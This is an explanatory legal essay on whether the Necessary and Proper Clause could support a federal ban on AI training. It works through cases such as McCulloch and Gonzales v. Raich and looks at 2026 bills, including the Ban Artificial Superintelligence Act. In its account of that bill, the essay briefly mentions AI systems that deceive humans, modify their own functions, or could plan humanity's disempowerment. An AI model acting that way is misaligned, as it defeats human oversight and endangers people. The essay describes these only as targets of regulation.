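# The Necessary and Proper Clause as support for a federal ban on AI training

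## What is the Necessary and Proper Clause, and why would an AI training ban need it?

The Necessary and Proper Clause is the last of the eighteen clauses in Article I, Section 8 of the United States Constitution, which lists most of the powers of Congress. It lets Congress pass laws that help carry out the other powers on the list. Much of federal law depends on it, because the list leaves out most of what a government does from day to day. A nationwide ban on training advanced AI would probably need the clause too, at least for training that stays inside one state and earns no money.

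### Listed powers

Congress can act only where the Constitution gives it the power to. Its enumerated powers include laying taxes, borrowing money, regulating commerce among the states and with foreign nations, coining money, running a postal service, declaring war and raising armies. The Tenth Amendment, in force since 1791, reserves all other powers to the states or the people.

The list gives Congress no general power to legislate for health, safety and morals. That power, which lawyers call the police power, belongs to the states. If the Ohio legislature decided that training large AI models was too dangerous, it could ban the practice in Ohio for that reason alone, as long as the ban complied with the federal Constitution and no federal law overrode it. If Congress reached the same view, it would still have to name the enumerated power that its ban carried out. Many federal criminal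 laws are written around this limit. Kidnapping has always been a matter for the states, so when Congress wanted a federal offence in 1932, it wrote the Federal Kidnapping Act around carrying a victim across a state line, which brought the crime within its power over interstate commerce.

Clause 18 softens this limit. It empowers Congress to pass whatever laws are "necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" the powers listed earlier in the section and all other powers that the Constitution vests in the federal government "or in any Department or Officer thereof". The wording addressed a known defect in the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which let each state keep every power not "expressly delegated" and so limited the national government to the powers literally stated in the text. During the ratification debates, Patrick Henry warned that the new clause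 would make federal power limitless, while James Madison thought the Constitution would be a dead letter without it.

An incidental power is one that Congress holds only because it serves a power listed in the Constitution. Congress used such a power in *Lambert v. Yellowley*, the 1926 case in which Justice Louis Brandeis gave the Necessary and Proper Clause its present name. The Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, covered liquor only for use as a beverage, but Congress also limited how much liquor a doctor could prescribe, because prescriptions offered an easy way around the ban. The Supreme Court upheld the limit by five votes to four, ruling that Congress could regulate medicinal liquor in order to enforce the ban on liquor as a beverage.

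### *McCulloch v. Maryland*

The Court had settled how to read the clause a century earlier, in a dispute about a bank. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, although the Constitution lists no power to charter banks or any other corporation. The federal government owned only a fifth of the shares, and many states resented the Bank for calling in loans it had made to them. In 1818 Maryland taxed banks that it had not chartered, and the Second Bank was the only one. It had to issue its notes on stamped paper or pay $15,000 a year. James McCulloch, the cashier of the Baltimore branch, issued unstamped notes, and an informer sued him for the penalty. Maryland's courts sided with the state, but in March 1819 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in an opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall.

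Maryland's argument depended on reading "necessary" as indispensable. The government could collect taxes and pay its debts without a bank, so on that reading the Bank was not necessary. Marshall answered that in ordinary speech the word often means no more than "convenient, or useful". He pointed out that the Constitution's provision on state import duties says "absolutely necessary", so the drafters knew how to set a stricter standard. He also noted that the clause appears among the powers of Congress, not among the limits on them. The strict reading would also have severely weakened the listed powers themselves. Congress could establish post offices, for instance, but might not be able to punish people who steal letters, because the Constitution doesn't mention that power.

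Marshall drew from this the test that courts still quote. "Let the end be legitimate, let it be within the scope of the Constitution", he wrote, and Congress may use any appropriate means that is "plainly adapted to that end", unless the Constitution prohibits it or it is inconsistent with the Constitution's letter and spirit. Alexander Hamilton had proposed nearly the same test in 1791, when he defended the first national bank against Thomas Jefferson and Madison.

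When the test is applied to an AI training ban, the main difficulty is showing that the ban serves an end the Constitution entrusts to Congress. Few would deny that forbidding training is a means adapted to preventing dangerous AI. Preventing dangerous AI, described that way, is not such an end, but regulating the interstate market in AI is. A defender of the ban therefore has to show that it serves the regulation of that market, which is harder the further the banned activity is from anything bought or sold.

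Marshall also warned that the Court would have to void a law if Congress, "under the pretext of executing its powers," legislated for purposes that the Constitution had not entrusted to it. The Court has not read this warning so broadly that it threatens every commerce regulation with a moral or protective aim. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), which upheld federal wage and hour rules, it held that courts do not review Congress's motives for regulating interstate commerce. A safety motive therefore would not by itself invalidate a federal ban on selling AI models across state lines. The warning probably has more force where the conduct is not commerce and the government needs the Necessary and Proper Clause to reach it.

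Some scholars think Marshall read "necessary" too broadly. The law professor Gary Lawson argues that Marshall turned the word into "convenient" and so allowed federal power to expand too far. The Court has not adopted Maryland's reading, though it has since found a separate limit in the word "proper".

### What the commerce power reaches

The enumerated power that fits AI most naturally is the commerce power, and the modern Court sorts what Congress may regulate under it into three categories:

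- the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways, waterways and communications networks
- the instrumentalities of interstate commerce, such as trucks and aircraft, together with people and things moving in it
- activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, even if they take place within one state.

The third category is the widest, but two decisions limit it. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on possessing a gun near a school, because possession is not an economic activity and the statute required no link to interstate commerce. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), it struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence, because the violence was not economic activity, even though Congress had made extensive findings about its economic cost.

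Where AI training falls depends partly on what training is. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For a language model, the developer starts with weights set roughly at random and feeds in text, broken into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of repetitions, the developer has a file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

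Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it, abbreviated FLOP. They often estimate this number by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25 operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 800 years for that, and ten thousand of them would need about a month. A law can set such a figure as a compute threshold and forbid, or require a licence for, any training run above it.

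Suppose a company trains a model in Virginia and sells access to it over the internet to customers in every state. The sales use a channel of interstate commerce, and the training is production for an interstate market, which the Court has let Congress regulate since *Darby*. The Court also accepted in *Champion v. Ames* (1903), a case about lottery tickets, that regulating interstate commerce can include forbidding some of it. A federal ban on this company's training runs would therefore face little trouble over enumerated powers, though the company might raise other objections.

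Suppose instead that a private foundation in Texas trains a model on its own machines, with data it gathered itself, and keeps the weights on its own disks for its own research. It sells nothing and gives nobody outside the state access. The first two categories fit badly because no product or service is moving anywhere. Under the third, the government could argue that the foundation is using costly equipment to make something with a market value, and that many such trainers together would affect the national market. The foundation could reply that it has bought and sold no AI, and that *Lopez* and *Morrison* forbid extending the category to noneconomic activity.

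Exempting the foundation would leave a gap in the ban, because weights trained noncommercially can do everything that weights trained for sale can. The government would therefore use the clause to make the larger-scheme argument that Congress may regulate local, noncommercial activity when leaving it alone would undercut a wider regulation of interstate commerce. Justice Antonin Scalia tied that argument to the clause most clearly in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a case about home-grown marijuana. The argument resembles the reasoning in *Lambert*, with the interstate AI market in place of beverage liquor and the foundation in place of the prescribing doctor, though it is much less certain that the resemblance holds.

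### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill now before Congress would raise the problem. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The House version appears to be H.R. 10538 of the 119th Congress, because *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) links the bill's name to the entry for H.R. 10538.

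The bill's permanent part forbids anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their announcement, gave two alternative definitions of the term. The first was a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second was a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The first definition seems to have narrowed before the bill's text came out. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only equals people would presumably not be covered.

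The temporary part is a pause on advanced AI, which according to Stan means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins adds that the department's secretary could change the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed and would have complete access to a lab's data centres and digital systems.

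Accounts differ on whether the bill would ban AI systems that can modify themselves. Casar told reporters the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan lists self-modification only as a warning sign the department would watch for. Under Casar's description, the bill would cover systems well short of superintelligence.

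The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. Individuals who violated or tried to circumvent the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Wilkins also reports that individual employees could face ten-year bans from working in the industry.

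The bill forbids both development and deployment. Training is one part of development, which would ordinarily also cover designing a model, fine-tuning an existing one, or distillation (training one model on another model's outputs). The ban on deployment is easier to defend as a regulation of commerce, because deployment usually means offering a product or service to the public. Training comes earlier and may never lead to a sale. But a superintelligence ban can hardly leave out training, because nobody knows with certainty what a model can do before training it. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous system from existing therefore has to act on something it can observe beforehand, such as the planned amount of compute.

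The sponsors' summary applies the superintelligence ban to any "person or entity", with no exception for research, private use or activity inside one state, so it does not exempt the Texas foundation. The pause would apply only to trainers with many chips, because of its 10^25 threshold. A hobbyist with one machine is far below that threshold, though the secretary could lower it.

The stated reasons for the bill are about safety. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Sanders argues that companies are losing control of their technology, and Casar speaks of the security, freedom and lives of Americans. Casar also complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison is awkward for a federal bill because food trucks are regulated mainly by states and cities,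 under a police power that Congress lacks. After *Darby*, the safety motive would not invalidate the parts of the bill that regulate a market, but a challenger could quote these statements against the parts that don't.

Congress has two usual ways to tie a criminal statute to the commerce power. It can write findings into the text about how the banned conduct affects interstate commerce, or it can add a jurisdictional element, which requires the prosecutor to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. Sanders and Casar mention neither in their summary, but this is weak evidence about the bill itself, since a one-page summary issued before the text would normally omit such details. Findings would help in court, though under *Morrison* they are not enough on their own. A jurisdictional element would help more, but the foundation could then argue that its own training run had no such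 link and so fell outside the statute.

The copy of Senator Josh Hawley's bill, S. 2938, on congress.wiki defines "interstate or foreign commerce", which suggests that the drafters meant to tie at least some of its rules to commerce. It also defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. A rule triggered by deployment applies once a developer provides that access. The Sanders and Casar bill applies earlier, during training, to models that may never be released.

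The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The idea may well outlast the bill. Wilkins reports that after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day one".

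A comprehensive training ban would forbid anyone in the country to train AI above a stated level, whether or not the trainer sells anything or crosses a state line. No court has ruled on whether the Necessary and Proper Clause could support such a ban as an essential part of a larger regulation of interstate commerce, and Congress has never passed one. Legal scholarship on the point seems to be thin or absent. Public criticism of the Sanders and Casar bill has focused on other issues; in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), for example, Del Schlangen objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. For now, any answer has to be inferred from cases on other subjects.

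## When can Congress reach local, noncommercial activity to protect a wider regulation?

The most important of those cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Six justices agreed that Congress could forbid seriously ill people to grow marijuana at home for their own use, even though state law allowed it and none of it was sold. Five of them relied mainly on Congress's power over activities that affect interstate commerce. Justice Scalia wrote separately, basing the result on the Necessary and Proper Clause, and a defender of a training ban would rely chiefly on his opinion.

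### The home-grown marijuana in *Raich*

In 1996 California voters passed Proposition 215, which let patients possess and grow marijuana for medical use if a doctor recommended it. Diane Monson grew her own, while Angel Raich, who could not, had two caregivers who grew it for her for free. Raich's doctor believed that going without it would cause her excruciating pain and could kill her. On 15 August 2002, county deputies and agents from the federal Drug Enforcement Administration came to Monson's home. The county officials concluded that her marijuana was lawful under state law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents seized and destroyed all six of her plants.

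The agents were enforcing the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which made it a crime to manufacture, distribute or possess any listed drug except as the Act allowed. Congress divided the drugs into five schedules according to their medical value and potential for abuse. Most had lawful medical uses, and the Act regulated those drugs through registration, production quotas, record-keeping and prescription rules. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the schedule for drugs with no accepted medical use, so it could be used lawfully only in federally approved research.

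Raich and Monson brought an as-applied challenge, which attacks a law only as it is used against certain people or conduct. They did not bring a facial challenge, which attacks a whole provision, and they accepted that Congress had the power to pass the Act. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with them. It treated their conduct as a separate class of activity because they grew and used marijuana within one state, without selling it, on medical advice and as state law allowed.

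The Supreme Court ruled against them on 6 June 2005. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Federal rules had allotted the farmer Roscoe Filburn 11.1 acres of wheat, but he sowed 23 and meant to use the excess on his own farm. The Court upheld the limit because home-grown wheat, added up across many farms, affected the market price Congress was trying to support. Stevens read *Wickard* to mean that Congress can regulate local production that is not for sale if it concludes that exempting such production would undercut its regulation of the interstate market in the same commodity.

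Stevens thought marijuana was much like wheat. High prices could draw home-grown wheat into the market, and demand could draw in patients' marijuana. Americans spent an estimated $10.5 billion on marijuana in 2000, and Oakland let Raich keep up to three pounds at a time, nearly 20 times what she used in a week. Stevens considered it irrelevant that Congress wanted to stabilise the wheat market but eliminate the marijuana market, because the power to regulate commerce in a product includes the power to prohibit it.

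Stevens applied rational-basis review, under which a court decides only whether Congress could reasonably have believed that the law serves its end. Congress had found that nobody could tell locally grown drugs from drugs grown elsewhere. Given that difficulty and the risk of diversion, Stevens concluded that Congress could reasonably expect an exemption to leave a "gaping hole" in the Act.

Stevens distinguished *Lopez* and *Morrison* in two ways. First, the challengers in those cases attacked an entire statute or provision, while Raich and Monson wanted the Court to carve exceptions out of a scheme they conceded was valid. Second, the Controlled Substances Act regulated economic activity, which Stevens defined, using a 1966 dictionary, as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities". Growing a plant for oneself is economic under that definition, so the majority had little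 need to decide whether Congress could also reach noneconomic activity. Stevens added that Congress often regulates commerce in a product by banning its possession, and he cited the federal laws on biological weapons and nuclear material among his examples.

### Scalia's concurrence

Scalia concurred only in the judgment, agreeing with the outcome but giving his own reasons. He reasoned that two of the three categories of commerce regulation, the channels and the instrumentalities of interstate commerce, are parts of that commerce, so the Commerce Clause covers them directly. The third category is activities that merely affect interstate commerce. Because these are not part of that commerce, he concluded, the power to regulate them cannot come from the Commerce Clause alone and must come from the Necessary and Proper Clause. He traced this view to *United States v. Coombs* (1838), which upheld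 a federal law against stealing goods from wrecked ships, even when the thief took them on dry land.

Basing the power on the Necessary and Proper Clause widens what Congress can do, because a substantial effect on commerce is then only one reason why regulating local activity might be necessary. Scalia therefore called the usual third category "incomplete" as well as misleading.

Scalia then distinguished two kinds of local regulation. In the first, Congress removes obstacles to interstate commerce, or restricts that commerce by removing things that stimulate it. This is the power over activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, and it supports federal laws against price-fixing within one state or racial discrimination by restaurants. Scalia accepted that *Lopez* and *Morrison* limit this power. Courts may not "pile inference upon inference" to connect noneconomic conduct,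 such as carrying a gun near a school, to the national economy.

Congress may also control local activity to make its regulation of an interstate market effective. The activity then does not have to be economic, and the government does not have to show that the activity itself substantially affects commerce. Scalia's test was whether the means are "reasonably adapted" to a legitimate end under the commerce power. He insisted that the two kinds of regulation are distinct, though they often overlap. He thought they did in *Wickard*, where home-grown wheat both affected the market and threatened the government's control of prices.

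Justice Scalia applied this reasoning to Raich and Monson. Congress had set out to extinguish the interstate market in Schedule I drugs, which the commerce power allows. It could also ban simple possession, which is not economic activity, if the ban was an appropriate means to that end. Marijuana is fungible, meaning one batch can replace another, and home-grown marijuana is "never more than an instant from the interstate market", so Congress did not have to trust California to keep it out of that market.

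### The precedents Scalia used

Scalia argued that the Court had long held his view, so the strength of that view depends partly on how well the older cases support it.

In the *Shreveport Rate Cases* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress cannot regulate a state's internal commerce "as such" but can take "all measures necessary or appropriate" to protect interstate commerce. Shreveport, Louisiana, competed with Dallas and Houston for the trade of eastern Texas. Railways charged far less for journeys within Texas, where a state commission set many of the rates. Sixty cents carried first-class freight 160 miles east from Dallas but only 55 miles into Texas from Shreveport. The federal Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the railways to stop charging more from Shreveport than they charged for equal distances from the Texas cities. The railways objected that Congress had no power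 over rates for journeys inside one state, but the Court upheld the order.

When Scalia quoted this passage, he left out the words "of interstate carriers", which describe the local transactions in the original. The same railways ran both local and interstate journeys, so the decision alone does not show that Congress can reach people who take no part in interstate commerce.

The U.S. Supreme Court removed that restriction in *United States v. Wrightwood Dairy Co.* (1942). The Secretary of Agriculture had set minimum prices that milk dealers in the Chicago area had to pay farmers. Wrightwood bought its milk from Illinois farmers, sold it in Illinois and never mixed it with milk from other states, which supplied about 40 per cent of the area's milk. An unregulated dealer could pay farmers less, undercut its rivals and force them to leave the market or lower their own prices. The Court held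 that Congress could regulate the price of interstate milk and had "every power needed to make that regulation effective", whether or not the dealer also did business across state lines.

Scalia found support for a power separate from Congress's power over activities that substantially affect interstate commerce in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Darby* (1941). The Fair Labor Standards Act barred goods from interstate commerce if the workers who made them were paid less than the minimum wage or denied required overtime pay. It also made employers keep records of wages and hours. The Court upheld the wage and hour rules for two reasons, one of which was their effect on commerce. Scalia pointed out that it upheld the record-keeping duty only because records were an appropriate means of enforcing the rest of the Act. A missing time sheet has no substantial effect on interstate commerce,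 but inspectors could hardly enforce the wage rules without time sheets.

These cases are good authority for controlling local activity to make a commerce regulation work. They are weaker authority for reaching noneconomic activity, because the regulated parties were railways, a milk dealer and a lumber manufacturer, all businesses. Scalia relied mainly on *Lopez* to extend the power to noneconomic activity. The Court said in that case that the ban on guns near schools was not "an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity" that would be undercut without the ban. Scalia inferred that if the ban had been such a part, Congress could have passed it even though carrying a gun is not economic activity.

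The inference is reasonable, but *Lopez* does not require it. The Court was explaining why the gun law failed, so it did not have to decide what would have made the law valid. In its next sentence, it described the relevant precedents as involving activities that "arise out of or are connected with a commercial transaction". A judge could read the two sentences together and conclude that even a local activity within a larger regulatory scheme must be commercial in some way. No other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, and lower courts are not bound to follow it.

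### The limits he kept

Scalia denied that his approach would give Congress a general police power. Under this approach, Congress can restrict local activity only alongside an actual regulation of an interstate market, so a standalone ban on a local activity would not qualify. The restriction must also be necessary to the wider regulation, in the sense that leaving the local activity alone could undercut that regulation.

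He added that the conditions in Marshall's test from *McCulloch* are "not merely hortatory". His example was *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Court struck down a federal law that made local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. Such a law is not "proper", because it violates state sovereignty. The drug law regulated private people and gave no orders to state officials, so this limit did not help Raich and Monson.

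The protection these limits offer depends on how strictly a court applies the word "necessary". Scalia did not apply it strictly. He asked whether Congress "could reasonably conclude" that exempting medical marijuana could undercut the national ban, and he did not require evidence that it would.

### O'Connor's objection

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, joined for most of her opinion by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas. She argued that the decision turned *Lopez* into a "drafting guide" and gave Congress an incentive to legislate broadly. If a local rule becomes valid once it is part of a comprehensive statute, Congress can save almost any such rule by writing a broader statute around it. By that reasoning, she suggested, Congress should have banned "transfer or possession of a firearm anywhere in the nation" in *Lopez*. That law would have restricted more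 people than the one the Court struck down, but would have been safer from challenge.

She also objected to how little proof the majority required. In *Wickard*, the parties had agreed on figures showing that farmers' own consumption could change the amount of wheat reaching the market by as much as 20 per cent. The government had no comparable figures for medical marijuana. In four California counties, registered patients made up less than half a per cent of the population. O'Connor accepted that Congress sometimes needs to ban even small amounts of a product that people make for themselves, but thought the government should have to show the need.

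For Justice O'Connor, relying on the Necessary and Proper Clause made little difference. Guns near schools, too, are never more than an instant from the interstate gun market, which Congress already regulated. She argued that, on Scalia's reasoning, the Court could have upheld the school-zone law as a way to enforce, for instance, the ban on licensed dealers selling guns to minors.

Scalia replied that the *Lopez* Court had expressly found that the school-zone law was not part of a larger economic regulation. He could not imagine a sensible regulation of the gun market that would need a ban on guns within 1,000 feet of a school and nowhere else. He thought that those who objected to making a rule's validity depend on how Congress packages it misunderstood the Necessary and Proper Clause. In his view, the Clause exists to let Congress do things in support of its listed powers that it could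 not do in isolation.

This is a good answer on the school-zone law but a weaker one to O'Connor's example of a national ban on transferring or possessing firearms. That ban would regulate an interstate market, so Scalia's test would probably allow its local parts. The remaining protection is largely political. Stevens wrote in a footnote that political checks would usually stop Congress from passing a sweeping statute just to reach something local. To reach a few local gun owners, Congress would have to overcome opposition from all the others too.

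### Thomas's objection

Thomas wrote a separate dissent. He read "commerce" as buying, selling, bartering and the transport that goes with them, which excludes growing a plant for one's own use. He treated the Necessary and Proper Clause as the harder question, and his starting point was close to Scalia's. Both asked whether regulating the local activity was necessary to regulate interstate commerce itself, rather than whether the activity was economic. They disagreed about how closely a court should check that need and whose activity it should consider.

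Thomas wanted an "obvious, simple, and direct relation" between the local ban and the interstate one. He conceded that a general ban on growing and possessing marijuana might meet that test, since unregulated growers and users could swell the interstate market, but he denied that it did so when applied to patients like Raich and Monson. California required a doctor's approval, ran a registry of patients with identification cards and prohibited diversion to other uses, so the police could tell patients from other users. Congress itself allowed morphine and amphetamines on prescription, and nobody claimed that this had undermined the federal drug laws. Even if some medical marijuana reached the illegal market, Thomas could not see how it would affect a market worth billions of dollars.

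He also argued that the ban was not "proper", because it took over the states' power to define crimes and protect health. If Congress could regulate six plants on this theory, he wrote, its powers "have no meaningful limits". He separately objected to Stevens's dictionary definition of economic activity, which he thought would let the federal government regulate "quilting bees, clothes drives, and potluck suppers".

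Scalia answered the first point with a passage from *McCulloch*, in which Marshall refused to make federal power depend on means that another government "may furnish or withhold". California could loosen its controls or fail to enforce them, and Congress was entitled to plan for that. On propriety, he replied that the commerce power has always let Congress override state policy towards private conduct, so a law is not improper just because it regulates something that states usually regulate.

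Thomas's argument about separable groups would matter most to someone who wanted an exemption from a broad federal ban. A court that followed him would ask whether the government could distinguish that person's group from everyone else, while a court that followed Stevens or Scalia would ask only whether Congress could reasonably have doubted that the government could do so.

### Machine guns and prairie dogs

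The Ninth Circuit soon applied *Raich* to homemade machine guns, which are much less interchangeable than marijuana. Robert Stewart sold rifle kits, and federal agents who searched his home found five machine guns he had made. Since 1986 federal law has banned private possession of machine guns, except those lawfully owned before the ban. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit overturned Stewart's machine-gun convictions, partly because it saw little connection between guns he had made himself and interstate commerce. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Raich*.

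In *United States v. Stewart* (2006), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions. The court treated the possession ban as part of comprehensive federal regulation of the firearms market, and reasoned that even a unique homemade gun could enter that market and affect supply and demand. It asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking so.

*Stewart* partly bears out O'Connor's prediction. Congress passed the Gun Control Act, the main statute in the scheme, in 1968 and added the machine-gun ban in 1986, so a ban on local activity can gain support from a market regulation that is already in place. But the case does not go as far as Scalia's most ambitious claim, because machine guns have a market and the court thought Stewart's guns could reach it.

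In 2017, the Tenth Circuit went further and upheld a federal rule against harming the Utah prairie dog on private and state land, although the animal lives only in Utah and has little commercial value. The court accepted that the rule was an essential part of the Endangered Species Act, which regulates a good deal of commerce overall. It considered whether the whole statute had a substantial effect on commerce rather than whether killing a prairie dog did.

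### The joint dissent in *NFIB*

Scalia later endorsed a narrower reading of *Raich* in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The case concerned the Affordable Care Act, which required most people to have health insurance and barred insurers from refusing sick people or charging them more. The government used a version of the larger-scheme argument. It said that without the requirement, healthy people would wait until they fell ill to buy insurance, which would make the rules for insurers unworkable.

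Scalia and Justices Anthony Kennedy, Thomas and Samuel Alito rejected this in a joint dissent. They wrote that in *Raich* the bans on growing and possessing marijuana were the only practicable way to enforce the ban on interstate traffic, because nobody could distinguish local marijuana from the rest. They considered the insurance requirement different because Congress had other ways to pursue its goals, such as imposing a surcharge on people who bought insurance late or denying them part of a tax credit.

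None of the opinions supporting the result in *Raich* had set such a test. Stevens treated the difficulty of telling one plant from another as a reason why Congress had acted rationally, and he did not ask whether Congress had any alternative. Scalia asked what Congress could reasonably conclude. If courts adopted the joint dissent's reading, a challenger could defeat a ban on local activity by pointing to a workable narrower rule. For a training ban, a central issue would then be whether exempting local trainers is practical.

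The reading comes from a dissent, so it does not bind lower courts. It still has some weight as evidence of how courts might narrow the argument, because two of the four dissenters were explaining a result they had voted for in *Raich*. Kennedy had joined the majority, and Scalia had supplied the most developed theory for the result.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 looks at first like another test of the larger-scheme argument. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owns or controls them, so that investigators could trace money laundering through shell companies. It potentially covered more than 30 million entities, including some that did no business. According to Thomson Reuters' *11th circuit upholds corporate transparency act*, a federal court in Alabama struck the Act down in 2024 because it regarded incorporation as noncommercial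 and purely local.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 16 December 2025, in an opinion by Judge Andrew Brasher that relied on a more direct ground than the larger-scheme argument. The court held that the Act was an exercise of the enumerated commerce power because it was "directed at the ownership and maintenance of corporations", according to WICPA's *Corporate Transparency Act, source of BOI reporting mandate, held constitutional* (2025). The law firm Cranfill Sumner adds, in *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*, that the court thought Congress could rationally find that all such activity, taken together, affects interstate commerce. The ruling therefore supports a broad view of what counts as economic, in line with Stevens's opinion in *Raich*, but gives little support to Scalia's claim that Congress can reach noneconomic activity.

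Challengers in a parallel Texas case had won an injunction in December 2024, but the Supreme Court put it on hold the next month. In 2026 they asked the justices to take up their case together with the Eleventh Circuit case. The Center for Individual Rights argued for them in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* that the Act regulated companies merely for existing. It relied on Chief Justice John Roberts's statement in *NFIB* that the power to regulate commerce presupposes some commercial activity to regulate. West Virginia and 24 other states filed a brief in the Eleventh Circuit case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-1201* (2026).

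By then the Treasury had moved to exempt Americans from the reporting duty. The government urged the Supreme Court to decline the Eleventh Circuit case because the exemption might leave nothing to decide, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*. The Court refused both petitions on the first day of its 2026 term, as MLex reported in *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). A refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the Eleventh Circuit's decision remains binding only on federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

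## Would a training ban be part of a larger scheme, or the whole of it?

Scalia's version of the larger-scheme argument works only where Congress has regulated an interstate market that local activity could undercut. Congress has not yet regulated the domestic market in AI models in that way. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Congress had done little to rein in the industry by September 2026, and the main AI safety bills introduced since then are not law. A training ban would therefore need to be part of a wider scheme, unless the ban itself could count as the scheme.

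### Candidate schemes

In *Raich*, the ban on growing marijuana at home protected the ban on selling it across the country. A training ban must likewise make the regulation of some market work better than it would without the ban. Market regulation that only makes the training ban easier to enforce is not enough.

Controls on computing hardware are often a poor candidate for the larger scheme, because their own purpose is to limit AI development. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release. It would also ban exports of chips and computers for training or deploying models at scale to countries without comparable laws. A university that trained a model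 on machines it already owned would break neither rule and would make neither harder to enforce. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour make a related argument against a moratorium, that better algorithms would let companies build stronger systems in the data centres they already have.

A hardware scheme would better support a training ban if it restricted what people could do with rented machines. Congress could, for example, require cloud companies to refuse any training run above a certain size unless the customer had a licence. Renting computing power is interstate commerce in most cases, so the commerce power would cover this rule directly. But customers with enough money could avoid it by buying their own chips. A ban that also covered privately owned machines would protect the rule for rented ones, much as the limit on wheat Filburn grew for his own use protected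 the limit on wheat for sale.

The data-centre bill's moratorium would also begin before Congress had passed the laws the bill calls for. A training ban that worked the same way would have no market regulation to protect in the meantime. The Sanders and Casar superintelligence bill partly avoids this problem, because the same act would create the new department and the system of company charters.

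The market in models and model access is a better candidate, and the federal government already controls some of it. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable in 2026, and calls the legal authorities behind the decision potentially questionable. Export controls regulate foreign commerce, so they would support a ban on local training only to the extent that locally trained models could end up abroad. Congress could also regulate imports. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), Hawley's S. 321, from January 2025, would prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology.

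### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Three proposals in Congress in December 2026 would regulate advanced models domestically. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals have not passed and, like the Sanders and Casar bill, would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

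The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists its referral to two House committees. The long title in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* describes federal oversight of development and deployment "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that the drafters had the commerce power in mind. The original bill would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one in internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

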